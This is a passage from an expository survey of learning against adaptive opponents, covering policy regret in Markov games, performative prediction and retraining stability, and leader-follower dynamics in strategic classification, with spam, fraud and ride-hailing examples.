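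Revealing the opponent's policy doesn't solve the problem for policy regret. As Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) point out in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, the learner sees how the opponent responded to the policy it used, but not how the opponent would have responded to another one. They model the opponent with a *response rule*, a function that maps the learner's recent policies, including the current one, to the opponent's policy for the episode. The opponent thus responds to a policy the learner has already committed to, like the follower in a Stackelberg game. In this model, a memory of $m=1$ means the opponent responds only to the current policy.

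Their main results cover four kinds of opponent. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions available to the learner, and $L$ the number of policies the opponent may use.

| Opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least $T$ |
| Limited memory, response rule may change | At least $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$ |
| Limited memory, fixed response rule | At least $T$ or $A^{HS}$, whichever is smaller |
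| Limited memory, fixed response rule, consistent | At most about $\sqrt{T}$, times factors for the size of the game |

**Unlimited memory.** The proof is the same as for single actions, except that the opponent punishes the learner's first policy for ever.

Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough if its response rule can change between episodes. The opponent in the proof has no memory, but it draws one of $L$ policies for each episode without revealing which, and the learner needs exponentially many episodes to find the policy that does best on average. If $A=2$ and $S=L=20$, then $(SA/L)^L$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the lower bound stays at or above order $T$ for roughly the first million episodes.

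If the opponent's response rule never changes, the learner can in principle try every policy and keep the best, but there can be too many to try. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each state at each step. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, each policy makes 50 such choices, so there are $2^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$. Trying one per second would take about 36 million years.

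Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the learner may have to try every policy. In their example, the opponent responds the same way to every policy except one, and the learner earns a reward only with that one. Two policies that differ in a single choice out of 50 may get completely different responses, so trying one reveals nothing about the other. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, what the learner discovers about a state is useful for every policy that reaches it.

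An opponent is *consistent* if its behaviour in a given state at a given step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state at that step. The learner can then learn the opponent's responses separately for each step and state. In the example, a deterministic policy chooses one of 2 actions in each of 10 states at each of 5 steps, so the learner has 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses to learn instead of $2^{50}$.

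In this example, if $m=1$ and the opponent also has 2 actions, the policy regret is at most about $50{,}000+500\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million episodes that is 550,000, about a tenth of the 5 million that the learner could earn. For longer memories, the learner holds each exploratory policy for many episodes and ignores the first $m-1$ of them, much as in mini-batching. The regret bound then also depends on how rarely the game reaches some states. If the least likely combination of state and action that can occur has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the main term is 100 times larger than if the game always reached every combination. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some such dependence is unavoidable but have not proved it.

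These algorithms need fewer episodes but not less computation. Before each episode, the $m=1$ version still searches all $2^{50}$ policies for the one with the highest estimated value.

### When neither side sees the whole state

A fraud team doesn't know which accounts a criminal controls, and the criminal doesn't know which of those accounts the team is watching. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games like this, in which each side sees only signals about the state. The opponent has limited memory and a fixed response rule. Arora replaces consistency with a smoothness condition, under which the opponent's response changes at most in proportion to the change it observes in the learner's policy. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps.

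The algorithm divides the run into *epochs* and uses one policy in each:

1. It finds the models of the game and the opponent that fit all the data so far reasonably well.
2. From these models and all available policies, it selects the pair with the highest predicted reward. This optimism leads it to try policies that might turn out to be very good.
3. It plays the selected policy for $m-1$ warm-up episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent's memory contains only this policy.
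4. It then plays the policy for up to 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. After each episode, it tests whether the selected model now fits the data much worse than the best available model. If so, the epoch ends early.
5. It keeps the data from the epoch, including one that ended early, and starts again.

The early-ending test is essential. An optimistic learner favours policies it has little information about, and some of these will be bad. Because the epochs keep doubling in length, a late one can take up about half of the run. Arora constructs a game that meets all the conditions, but where a fixed epoch schedule without the test has an expected policy regret of at least $T/4$, or 250,000 over a million episodes.

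With the test, policy regret grows as about $\sqrt{d_E T}$, where $d_E$, the *Eluder dimension*, measures how many policies the learner may have to try before it can predict the results of the rest. Arora also proves a lower bound that matches this rate in $T$ and $d_E$, but not in the length of an episode or the opponent's memory. The proof uses an ordinary bandit problem with $d$ options and an opponent who always does the same thing. With 100 options and a million episodes, the bound is of order 10,000. The unavoidable regret in this proof therefore comes entirely from having many options to compare, not from the opponent adapting.

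The upper bound is useful only for very long runs. Suppose each side in the earlier game (10 states, 2 actions per side, 5 steps) can receive 10 different signals, each informative on its own. The bound from Arora's formulas then exceeds the worst possible loss for about the first 3 billion episodes, even if we ignore constants, logarithms and the terms for the opponent's memory and response rule.

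Arora extends the result to opponents whose memory fades gradually. If each past policy loses 10 per cent of its influence with every episode, a learner in a run of a million episodes needs about 145 warm-up episodes each time it changes policy. Frequent updates would waste many episodes, since the learner can't use the warm-up data.

### Comparing with strategies that also respond

The measures so far compare the learner with one fixed action or policy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes *repeated policy regret*, which compares the learner with strategies that may respond to the history of play. In this comparison, the opponent also responds to the history that the alternative strategy would have produced.

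The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and both earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does, so two players who each achieve low external regret defect almost all the time and earn about 0.2 per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round.

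Tit-for-tat still fails when measured by external regret. With the opponent's cooperation held fixed, always defecting would have earned 1 per round, so the regret is 0.4 per round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds. Repeated policy regret accounts for the opponent's retaliation. A player who defects once gains 0.4, but the opponent defects in the next round. The player then earns 0 by cooperating again or 0.2 by defecting again, instead of 0.6. Defection brings a net gain only in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond, so the repeated policy regret is 0.4 for the whole run.

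Liu and colleagues prove that low repeated policy regret is possible only if the strategy used for comparison does not change too quickly and neither it nor the opponent has perfect recall. Limiting the opponent's memory to the last round is not enough, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. In their example, the opponent's second move depends on the learner's first move, and from then on the opponent repeats its own previous move. The learner's first move therefore affects the whole game, even though the opponent remembers only one round. Such an opponent can make the learner lose at least 0.125 more per round than the best alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arora and colleagues' definition of bounded memory excludes this opponent, because the losses still depend on the learner's first move.

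For most of their positive results, Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially. Their formal condition limits how much any history can change the probability of an action, and it rules out actions that have zero probability after one history but not after another. This excludes tit-for-tat, which switches from certain cooperation to certain defection after a single move. One of their algorithms works under a weaker condition, which tit-for-tat would satisfy if it occasionally made the opposite move. That algorithm also requires the opponent's strategy to change slowly over time.

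### When the response jumps

The positive results for Markov games assume that the opponent responds to similar policies in similar ways. Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend this assumption by arguing that a self-interested opponent, unlike a merely malicious one, has reason to be consistent. That is plausible for some of the settings they have in mind, such as taxation, where a small increase in the rate may cause a few more people to move away.

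But self-interested opponents also plan ahead, which can make them inconsistent. Suppose a fraudster tests a stolen card with a small payment before trying a large purchase. If the bank starts blocking the large purchases, the fraudster has no reason to run the test and stops doing it. The fraudster's behaviour at the small-payment step has then changed even though the bank's policy at that step hasn't, which the formal definition of consistency doesn't allow.

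A newly found exploit is a more serious problem. Suppose two versions of a spam filter differ only in how they read one rare type of attachment, and a bug in the second version lets through every message with such an attachment. Once spammers discover the bug, they may switch entirely to sending these attachments. Their behavior then changes even towards the parts of the filter that both versions share, so the provider's experience with the first version is a poor guide to the second.

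Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow for small departures from consistency, but their guarantee weakens as the departures get larger and the run gets longer. They measure each departure by the ratio between the probabilities of an action under the two responses. This ratio is infinite if spammers never use an attachment against one version and sometimes use it against the other. Arora's smoothness condition has a similar limitation. If the opponent sees two policies differ in 0.1 per cent of their choices and changes its response completely, the condition holds only with a constant of at least 1,000. A larger constant allows more possible response rules, which can make the bound much weaker. If the response is discontinuous, no constant is large enough.

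Some condition of this kind is necessary. Arora reports a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang (2025) in which, without such a condition, policy regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, even though the opponent has limited memory and a fixed response rule. The difficult case resembles the search through $2^{50}$ policies, where nearly all versions of a filter have some flaw that opponents can exploit and the provider must find one of the few that don't. A single flawed version is not enough to make regret grow this way, because the provider can withdraw it once the spam gets through.

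Exploits also take time to find, which conflicts with the assumption of limited memory and a fixed response rule. Suppose a filter lets through 2 spam messages per hundred for 26 weeks, then 40 per hundred after someone discovers a flaw. The spammers' response has changed even though the filter is the same. A provider that uses mini-batching with four-week blocks would measure a loss of 2 per hundred and conclude that the filter is good. To measure the long-run loss, it would need blocks of more than 26 weeks, and could then make fewer than ten decisions in five years.

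Arora's early-ending test might detect the jump, since the old model would stop fitting the new data. But the algorithm keeps all its earlier data, most of which would describe spammers who didn't yet know about the flaw. Restart methods for drifting environments discard old data, which would help the learner catch up here. But their guarantees assume that the timing of changes doesn't depend on what the learner does. Arora lists learning against opponents whose response rule changes over time as an open problem.

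## Retraining on data that the policy has altered

Most organisations retrain on recent data, deploy the result and repeat, as the mail provider does with its Monday update. Few hold a policy in place for months to learn how an opponent responds to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study what happens when organisations retrain this way and the deployed model changes the data. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

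Unlike the bank's prediction, which helps make itself true, some predictions make the outcome they forecast less likely. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a hospital that gives extra care to patients who are predicted to be readmitted, so fewer of them come back. They also note that patients who know about the extra care might exaggerate their symptoms to get it.

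### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $z$. Retraining chooses the model that would have had the lowest average loss on the data produced under the current one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

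A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Performative stability differs from performative optimality much as external regret differs from policy regret. A stable model has the lowest risk on the data that its own deployment produces, whereas an optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce. A performatively optimal model is therefore the best choice for a Stackelberg leader, who commits first and anticipates the response.

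Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a model that forecasts coin tosses. It gives a probability of heads of $1/2+\theta$ to coins that favour heads and $1/2-\theta$ to coins that favour tails. The true probabilities are $1/2+b+\varepsilon\theta$ and $1/2-b-\varepsilon\theta$, so the coins have a bias of their own, $b$, and the forecast adds to it. Suppose $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. The stable model has $\theta=0.25$ and correctly forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads for the first kind of coin. The optimal model has $\theta=1/3$ and forecasts 83 per cent when the true chance is 77 per cent. Its forecasts are slightly wrong, but they make the coins more biased and so easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

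The framework assumes that $D$ never changes, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. This excludes exogenous drift and spammers who take six months to find a flaw in a filter. It also does not distinguish hostile responses from harmless ones.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a spam filter learns a single number $\theta$, the weight it gives to the word "cheap" as evidence of spam. A negative weight means that the word suggests legitimate mail. If the filter ignores the word, the correct weight is 1. Spammers avoid the word in proportion to the weight the filter gives it, which lowers the correct weight to $1-\varepsilon\theta$. With squared loss, retraining sets the filter's weight to the correct value for the latest mail, so

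$$\theta_{t+1}=1-\varepsilon\theta_t.$$

| Response | Start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Stable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| ε = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | 0.4 |
| ε = 1.5, with a penalty on large weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.406 | 0.195 | 0.286 |

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, each retraining halves the distance to the stable value of 2/3. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, the stable value is 0.4, but each retraining multiplies any distance from it by 1.5, so the weights swing more and more widely. Once the filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1, spammers avoid the word so much that it appears mostly in legitimate mail. The retrained filter then treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and spammers fill their messages with it.

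Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever

$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity* of the data, the furthest that the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. They measure this movement by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- $\beta$ is the *smoothness* of the loss, a cap on how quickly its slope changes when the parameters or the data change.
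- $\gamma$ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum. It is unrelated to the discount factor of a Markov decision process, which has the same symbol.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\rho$. In the spam example $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so $\rho=\varepsilon$. Reducing the initial distance a thousandfold takes 10 retrainings if $\rho=0.5$ but almost 700 if $\rho=0.99$, which is about 13 years of weekly updates.

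Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. For instance, a loss that is linear in $\theta$ has no curvature, so its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of this kind in which retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly the data respond to the policy.

They also simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but failed to converge when they were easy to change. A variant that made one small adjustment to the model each round also converged when the features were hard to change, although none of its settings met the theorem's condition. The condition, though sufficient for convergence, can therefore be much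 stricter than necessary.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong responses by assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. For a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video, this *stable signal* might be the video's quality. The platform's prediction also matters, because it promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Hardt shows that *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions, can make retraining converge even if the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. With a penalty of size $\delta$, the spam example becomes

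$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1-\varepsilon\theta_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges if $\varepsilon<1+\delta$. The last row of the table uses $\delta=1$. The weight settles at 0.286, where the correct value is 0.571, so the filter gives the word only half the weight it should.

Hardt also shows how to find the original stable value from two retrainings, even if the sequence is diverging. In the second row of the table, the weight first rises by 1 and then falls by 1.5. The ratio of these changes gives $\varepsilon=1.5$, so the stable value is $1/(1+1.5)=0.4$. The provider could deploy that weight immediately, but it would have to stop ordinary retraining, because retraining would magnify any small error. The calculation assumes that the response is linear and stays the same. Hardt notes that if the signal or the response changes between rounds, for example because spammers become quicker to drop a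 blocked word, the ratio no longer isolates the strength of the response.

### Responses with a threshold

Suppose $\theta$ is a spam filter's estimate of the share of spam that uses images. In this example from Perdomo and colleagues, spammers send only images (outcome 1) if $\theta<1/2$ and only text (outcome 0) if $\theta\ge 1/2$. A filter that starts at 0 receives only images and retrains to 1. It then receives only text and retrains to 0, and this cycle repeats forever. Its squared loss is 1 every round, the worst possible. No estimate is stable, not even one half, which has the optimal loss of 1/4. Spammers would respond to it by sending only text, and retraining would return 0.

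Sudden changes like this are common where organisations act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention Wisconsin public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. The actual graduation rate jumps at the cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction can noticeably affect the outcome.

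Even when a stable model exists, it may be impractical to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding one becomes *PPAD-complete* when $\rho$ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. Finding a stable model is then among the hardest problems in the class, as is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

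The result holds even for squared loss and data that respond linearly, as in the spam example. The stable value of 0.4 was easy to calculate there because the example had only one parameter. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another and must each stay within limits. The required precision determines how far $\rho$ must exceed 1. The proof covers problems with $\rho$ up to about 1.07 for an error tolerance of 0.001, and up to about 1.007 for 0.0001. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the problem only by retraining may need exponentially many retrainings. They warn against adding regularisation just to bring $\rho$ below 1, because this can remove the meaningful solutions. Hardt's penalty avoids that problem in the simplest linear model, where it only shrinks the solution by a known factor.

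These are worst-case results about finding one model. Farina and Perdomo show that the problem becomes much easier if the provider may choose at random among several. Their method uses a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average external regret shrinks towards zero:

1. In each round $t$, the learner deploys a model $\theta_t$ and observes a data point $z_t$ drawn from $D(\theta_t)$.
2. The algorithm uses all the data so far to choose the next model.
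3. After $T$ rounds, the learner forms a *mixture* that selects each of the $T$ models with equal probability.

The mixture is stable if no fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The no-regret guarantee is almost the same condition, since it compares the learner with every fixed model on the data $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and it holds even though each $z_t$ depends on $\theta_t$. The observed data differ from the expected data only by chance, and these differences average out to zero, so the mixture is within $\text{Regret}_T/T$ of being stable, in expectation. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, so it covers thresholds and newly discovered exploits.

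In the image example, the learner can retrain on all past mail instead of only the latest batch. Its estimates are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, approaching one half. The spammers keep switching between images and text, but their mail averages out to half of each, and no fixed estimate does better on that mixture than one half. By Farina and Perdomo's formula, the models are within 0.056 of stability after 100 rounds and within 0.008 after 1,000. An equal mixture of the original estimates, 0 and 1, would not be stable, because its loss is 1 while a fixed estimate of one half would have a loss of 1/4 on the same mail.

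To use the mixture after training, Farina and Perdomo must also assume that people respond to the particular model drawn for them, as a student might respond to the help that follows one prediction. Spammers may instead see only the filter's average behaviour over many messages and adapt to that. The guarantee for the training rounds is more robust, and Farina and Perdomo extend it to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models and to several learners who influence one another's data.

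### Stable models can be bad models

If the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how much the loss changes when the data change. But the definition of stability does not require a low loss. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

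A change to the coin example shows how retraining can lead there. Suppose the coins have no bias of their own and the forecast influences them more strongly, with $b=0$, $\varepsilon=0.8$ and $\theta$ between −0.5 and 0.5. A model with $\theta=0.5$ forecasts heads with certainty for the first kind of coin, and the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The average squared error is 0.10. Retraining corrects the forecast to 90 per cent, but this weakens the bias, so the coin lands heads only 82 per cent of the time and the error rises to 0.15. Each further retraining lowers the forecast and raises the error, until the process converges to a forecast of 50 per cent for a fair coin. That model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but its error of 0.25 is the highest of any model in the range.

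Farina and Perdomo's guarantee has the same weakness as external regret. In their version for history-dependent data, even the learner that keeps repeating the action its opponent punishes counts as stable. When retraining no longer changes a provider's filter, the provider has learned only that no other filter would do better on the current mail.

Finding optimal models is also hard, for example in *strategic classification*, where people change their features to get a better decision. Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier work showing that finding the best classifier is NP-hard. They prove that even finding a classifier that no single-label change would improve is as hard as a class of local search problems with no known efficient solution.

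### Policies that make a sequence of decisions

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends these ideas to Markov decision processes. The rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$ depend on the deployed policy $\pi$. A policy is stable if it is best for the environment that results from deploying it, and optimal if it has the highest return once the environment has responded.

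Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If a policy takes the first action with probability $\theta$, that action earns $1/2-\varepsilon\theta$ and the second earns $1/2+\varepsilon\theta$. These could be the rewards of a fraud team that either inspects a payment or lets it through. More inspections deter criminals, so each inspection finds less and letting a payment through becomes safer. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the best policy inspects a quarter of payments. Inspections then earn 0.45 and other payments 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A team that retrains on these data would conclude that inspecting is the worse action and stop doing it. The criminals would return, and the average would fall to 0.5. Never inspecting is stable because both actions then earn the same.

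Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner uses enough regularisation. Their version penalises policies that concentrate on a few combinations of state and action. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ must exceed

$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and $\gamma$ is here the discount factor. For 10 states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda$ has to be about 2 million. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a policy trained with this penalty would practically ignore the rewards.

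Much weaker penalties were enough in the experiments, where a learner steered a character across a grid while other agents could override its moves at some loss of reward. With $\lambda=1$, retraining failed to converge when the other agents switched abruptly to whatever seemed best. When they responded more smoothly, retraining converged as long as $\lambda$ was large enough.

Opponents often need time to adjust. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this by making the next environment depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. If the policy stays the same, the environment gradually settles. For example, if each round closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between the current environment and the settled one, closing 95 per cent of the original gap takes 29 rounds. A learner that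 retrains sooner fits its policy to an environment that is still changing.

One remedy is to deploy each policy for several rounds before retraining, much like mini-batching against an opponent with memory. Rank and colleagues also propose a version that keeps data from several rounds rather than only the last. It needs fewer samples per round when the environment changes slowly, and in their simulations it converged significantly faster than the other methods. All these methods aim for stable policies, so any of them might drop the fraud team's inspections.

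A method that seeks an optimal policy has to estimate how the environment will respond to a change in the policy. The most direct way is to deploy slightly different policies and compare the results once the environment has responded. In the fraud example, inspecting 10 per cent of payments earns an average of 0.516 and inspecting 20 per cent earns 0.524, so the team should inspect more. But if the reward from a single payment has a standard deviation of 0.5, the team needs about 31,000 payments at each rate for this difference to be twice its standard error. It also has to wait for the criminals to adjust each time it changes the rate. A policy with many parameters has far more variations to test.

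### Whether exploiting a pattern destroys it

Trivedi and colleagues make a broader claim about policies trained on past behaviour. The more aggressively a policy exploits a regularity, they argue, the faster others adapt in ways that make it disappear. They call this property *self-undermining*. Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be the policy's performance on historical data and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ its performance once others have responded. A policy with parameters $\theta$ is self-undermining if the change that most improves the first makes the second worse:

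$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}}<0.$$

With one other party, whose policy is $\mu$, the effect of a small change in $\theta$ has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\mu}\cdot\frac{d\mu}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the gain if the other party carries on as before, and the second is the effect of its response. Suppose an email provider's stricter filter would catch 10 more spam messages per hundred if spammers did nothing. If their response gets 4 more through, the filter still catches 6 more than the old one did. If it gets 15 more through, the filter catches 5 fewer, even though it did better in tests on old mail.

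Trivedi and colleagues prove that a policy is self-undermining if others respond smoothly, their responses harm it, and those responses are large enough. The proof is sound, but it assumes most of its conclusion, and whether responses are that large is an empirical question. The proof also addresses only the size of the response, so the claim about faster adaptation remains a conjecture, as does their suggestion that more capable systems provoke sharper shifts. Because the proof requires a smooth response, it doesn't cover sudden switches such as the one from text to images.

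They identify three channels through which adaptation occurs:

- **People** change their habits and skills. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which regular users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, and writers who used predictive text chose less varied words.
- **Institutions** rewrite their rules. Tax authorities that select returns for audit by algorithm revise their criteria as taxpayers and their advisers adjust to them.
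- **Algorithms** respond to other algorithms. Search-optimisation tools reverse-engineer each change in a search engine's ranking. Electrical devices that respond to the same price signal may all switch on together and then all switch off when the price spikes, much like the retraining sequence that alternates between 0 and 1.

These examples are good evidence that deployed systems change their surroundings, but weaker evidence that they undermine themselves by doing so. People who lose their sense of direction aren't responding strategically to a navigation system, and they may come to depend on it more. In the coin example, the response to a bolder forecast makes the forecaster more accurate. The argument fits best where the other party gains when the policy fails, as in search optimisation, tax evasion and spam.

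Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a capable system could predict and plan for how others will adapt to it. They argue that historical data can't show how people will respond to a system that has never existed, that people may also adapt to the predictions, and that there are too many possible joint responses to model. Their argument is plausible but doesn't prove that such prediction is impossible. Hardt's method recovers a linear response from two retrainings, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithms can learn the responses of a consistent opponent. Both learn from deployment instead of historical data, which partly supports Trivedi and colleagues' point about historical data. Both also require a response rule that stays the same while the learner studies it, and an opponent who benefits from being unpredictable has a reason to change it.

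## How the speed and rule of updating can be exploited

Opponents can study how an organisation retrains its models, as well as respond to each new model. If spammers know how often a provider retrains its filter and on what data, they can choose today's messages to influence next week's filter.

### Leaders and followers

A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most against the opponent's given strategy. In a *Stackelberg game*, the *leader* commits to a strategy, and the *follower* observes it and plays a best response. The *Stackelberg value* is the most the leader can earn by committing. The leader may commit to a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a fixed probability to each action. Theorists usually assume that a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader prefers.

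In the invented game below, a bank either investigates payments or lets them through. The first number in each cell is the bank's payoff and the second is the fraudster's. An investigation costs the bank 1 and never recovers stolen money, but it gets the fraudster arrested.

| | Fraudster attacks | Fraudster stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lets payments through | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bank investigates | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

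A bank that makes a new decision each day never investigates, because letting payments through earns it 1 more than investigating, whatever the fraudster does. The fraudster therefore attacks, and the bank earns 1. If the bank instead commits to investigating half of all payments, the fraudster gains nothing on average by attacking. The fraudster stays away, and the bank earns 2.5, its Stackelberg value. If the bank then retrained on its own data, it would stop investigating, like the fraud team that inspected payments.

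### The slower side leads

One side can lead without announcing a commitment. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. The faster side has time to settle on its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side can lead by choosing its next move with that response in mind. In the paper's terms, an organisation is *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the people its model judges, and *reactive* if it updates faster.

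Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it, which makes them followers. If the provider instead retrains every two hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the filter adapts to each batch of spam 84 times before the next one. How well a message gets past the current filter then hardly matters, because almost all of that week's clicks depend on the retrained versions. The spammers now do best by choosing the messages that lead to the most favourable retrained filter, which makes them leaders.

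Zrnic and colleagues prove that ordinary learning methods can reach either outcome. They divide time into epochs. In each one, the slower side updates once, then the faster side updates many times. A reactive organisation only needs a method that converges on its best response within each epoch, such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its loss. If the agents learn well from experience, average losses on both sides approach those of the game in which the agents lead. This result holds in the limit of infinitely many updates and epochs, and it doesn't include an estimate of how long convergence takes.

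A proactive organisation can search for the best commitment by deploying slightly altered models, much as the fraud team could compare two inspection rates. With the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, its total shortfall against the best commitment grows as about $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ over $T$ epochs, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With one parameter and 10,000 epochs, which take about 190 years if each epoch lasts a week, the average shortfall per epoch is of order 0.1, ignoring constants.

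Leading is not always an advantage. Suppose a bank predicts loan applicants' reliability by multiplying one feature by a weight. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and it equals reliability exactly before anyone manipulates it. All applicants can inflate it by up to 2. The formulas of Zrnic and colleagues then give these results.

| | Applicants inflate by | Bank's weight | Rise in predicted reliability | Bank's loss |
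|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the bank leads, applicants inflate the feature as much as they can, so the bank gives it little weight. When the applicants lead, they know that inflating it by $m$ will cause the bank to lower the weight to $1/(1+m^2)$. Their scores then rise by $m/(1+m^2)$, which is highest at $m=1$, so they limit the inflation and both sides gain. The example depends on a very simple model, since a bank that could also subtract a constant from every prediction would cancel a uniform inflation.

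Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Only the people who belong in the negative class manipulate their features, and neither side does worse when these people lead, whatever the original data look like. In simulations with 100 data points and 50,000 epochs, both sides did strictly better when these people led, provided they could shift their feature by up to 2 and either 10 or 50 per cent of the data points were positive. The order made no difference in the long run when the limit was 1 or when 90 per cent were positive. In a second set of simulations, with a penalty for manipulation instead of a limit, letting these people lead was again better, except when the penalty was high and most data points were positive.

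These results don't show that organisations should generally prefer to follow. The bank in the fraud game earns 2.5 as leader and 1 as follower. Zrnic and colleagues studied only linear and logistic regression, with people who want a higher score.

### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing drivers have exploited a fast-reacting pricing algorithm. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* describes an Uber fare as a base cost plus a surge fee that depends on the balance of supply and demand. A study by Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, described by the University of Warwick, found that drivers organised mass "switch-offs" to create a local shortage and trigger the surge fee, then logged back on to collect the higher fares. The Washington Examiner's *Disrupting the Disruptors* reports that the researchers interviewed drivers in New York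 and London and read more than 1,000 posts on a drivers' forum, where one wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge."

Zrnic and colleagues cite drivers logging off to raise prices as a case in which the people being managed lead. The drivers can do this because the platform reprices quickly. Suppose a driver normally earns $30 an hour. Logging off for 15 minutes and then working for 45 minutes at 1.6 times the usual rate brings in $36. If the platform adjusted its prices only once a day, the driver would just lose $7.50 by spending those 15 minutes offline.

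The plan requires cooperation. A driver who stays online while the others log off earns $43.50 in that hour, so everyone has a reason to let the others create the shortage. The loan applicants have the same problem. Once the bank has settled on a weight of 0.5, an applicant who inflates the feature by 2 instead of 1 raises the prediction by 1 instead of 0.5. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the whole population as a single player, which suits a large spam operation better than thousands of independent applicants. Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that some drivers coordinated, but not of how often they succeeded or how much they earned.

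### Training a learner and then switching

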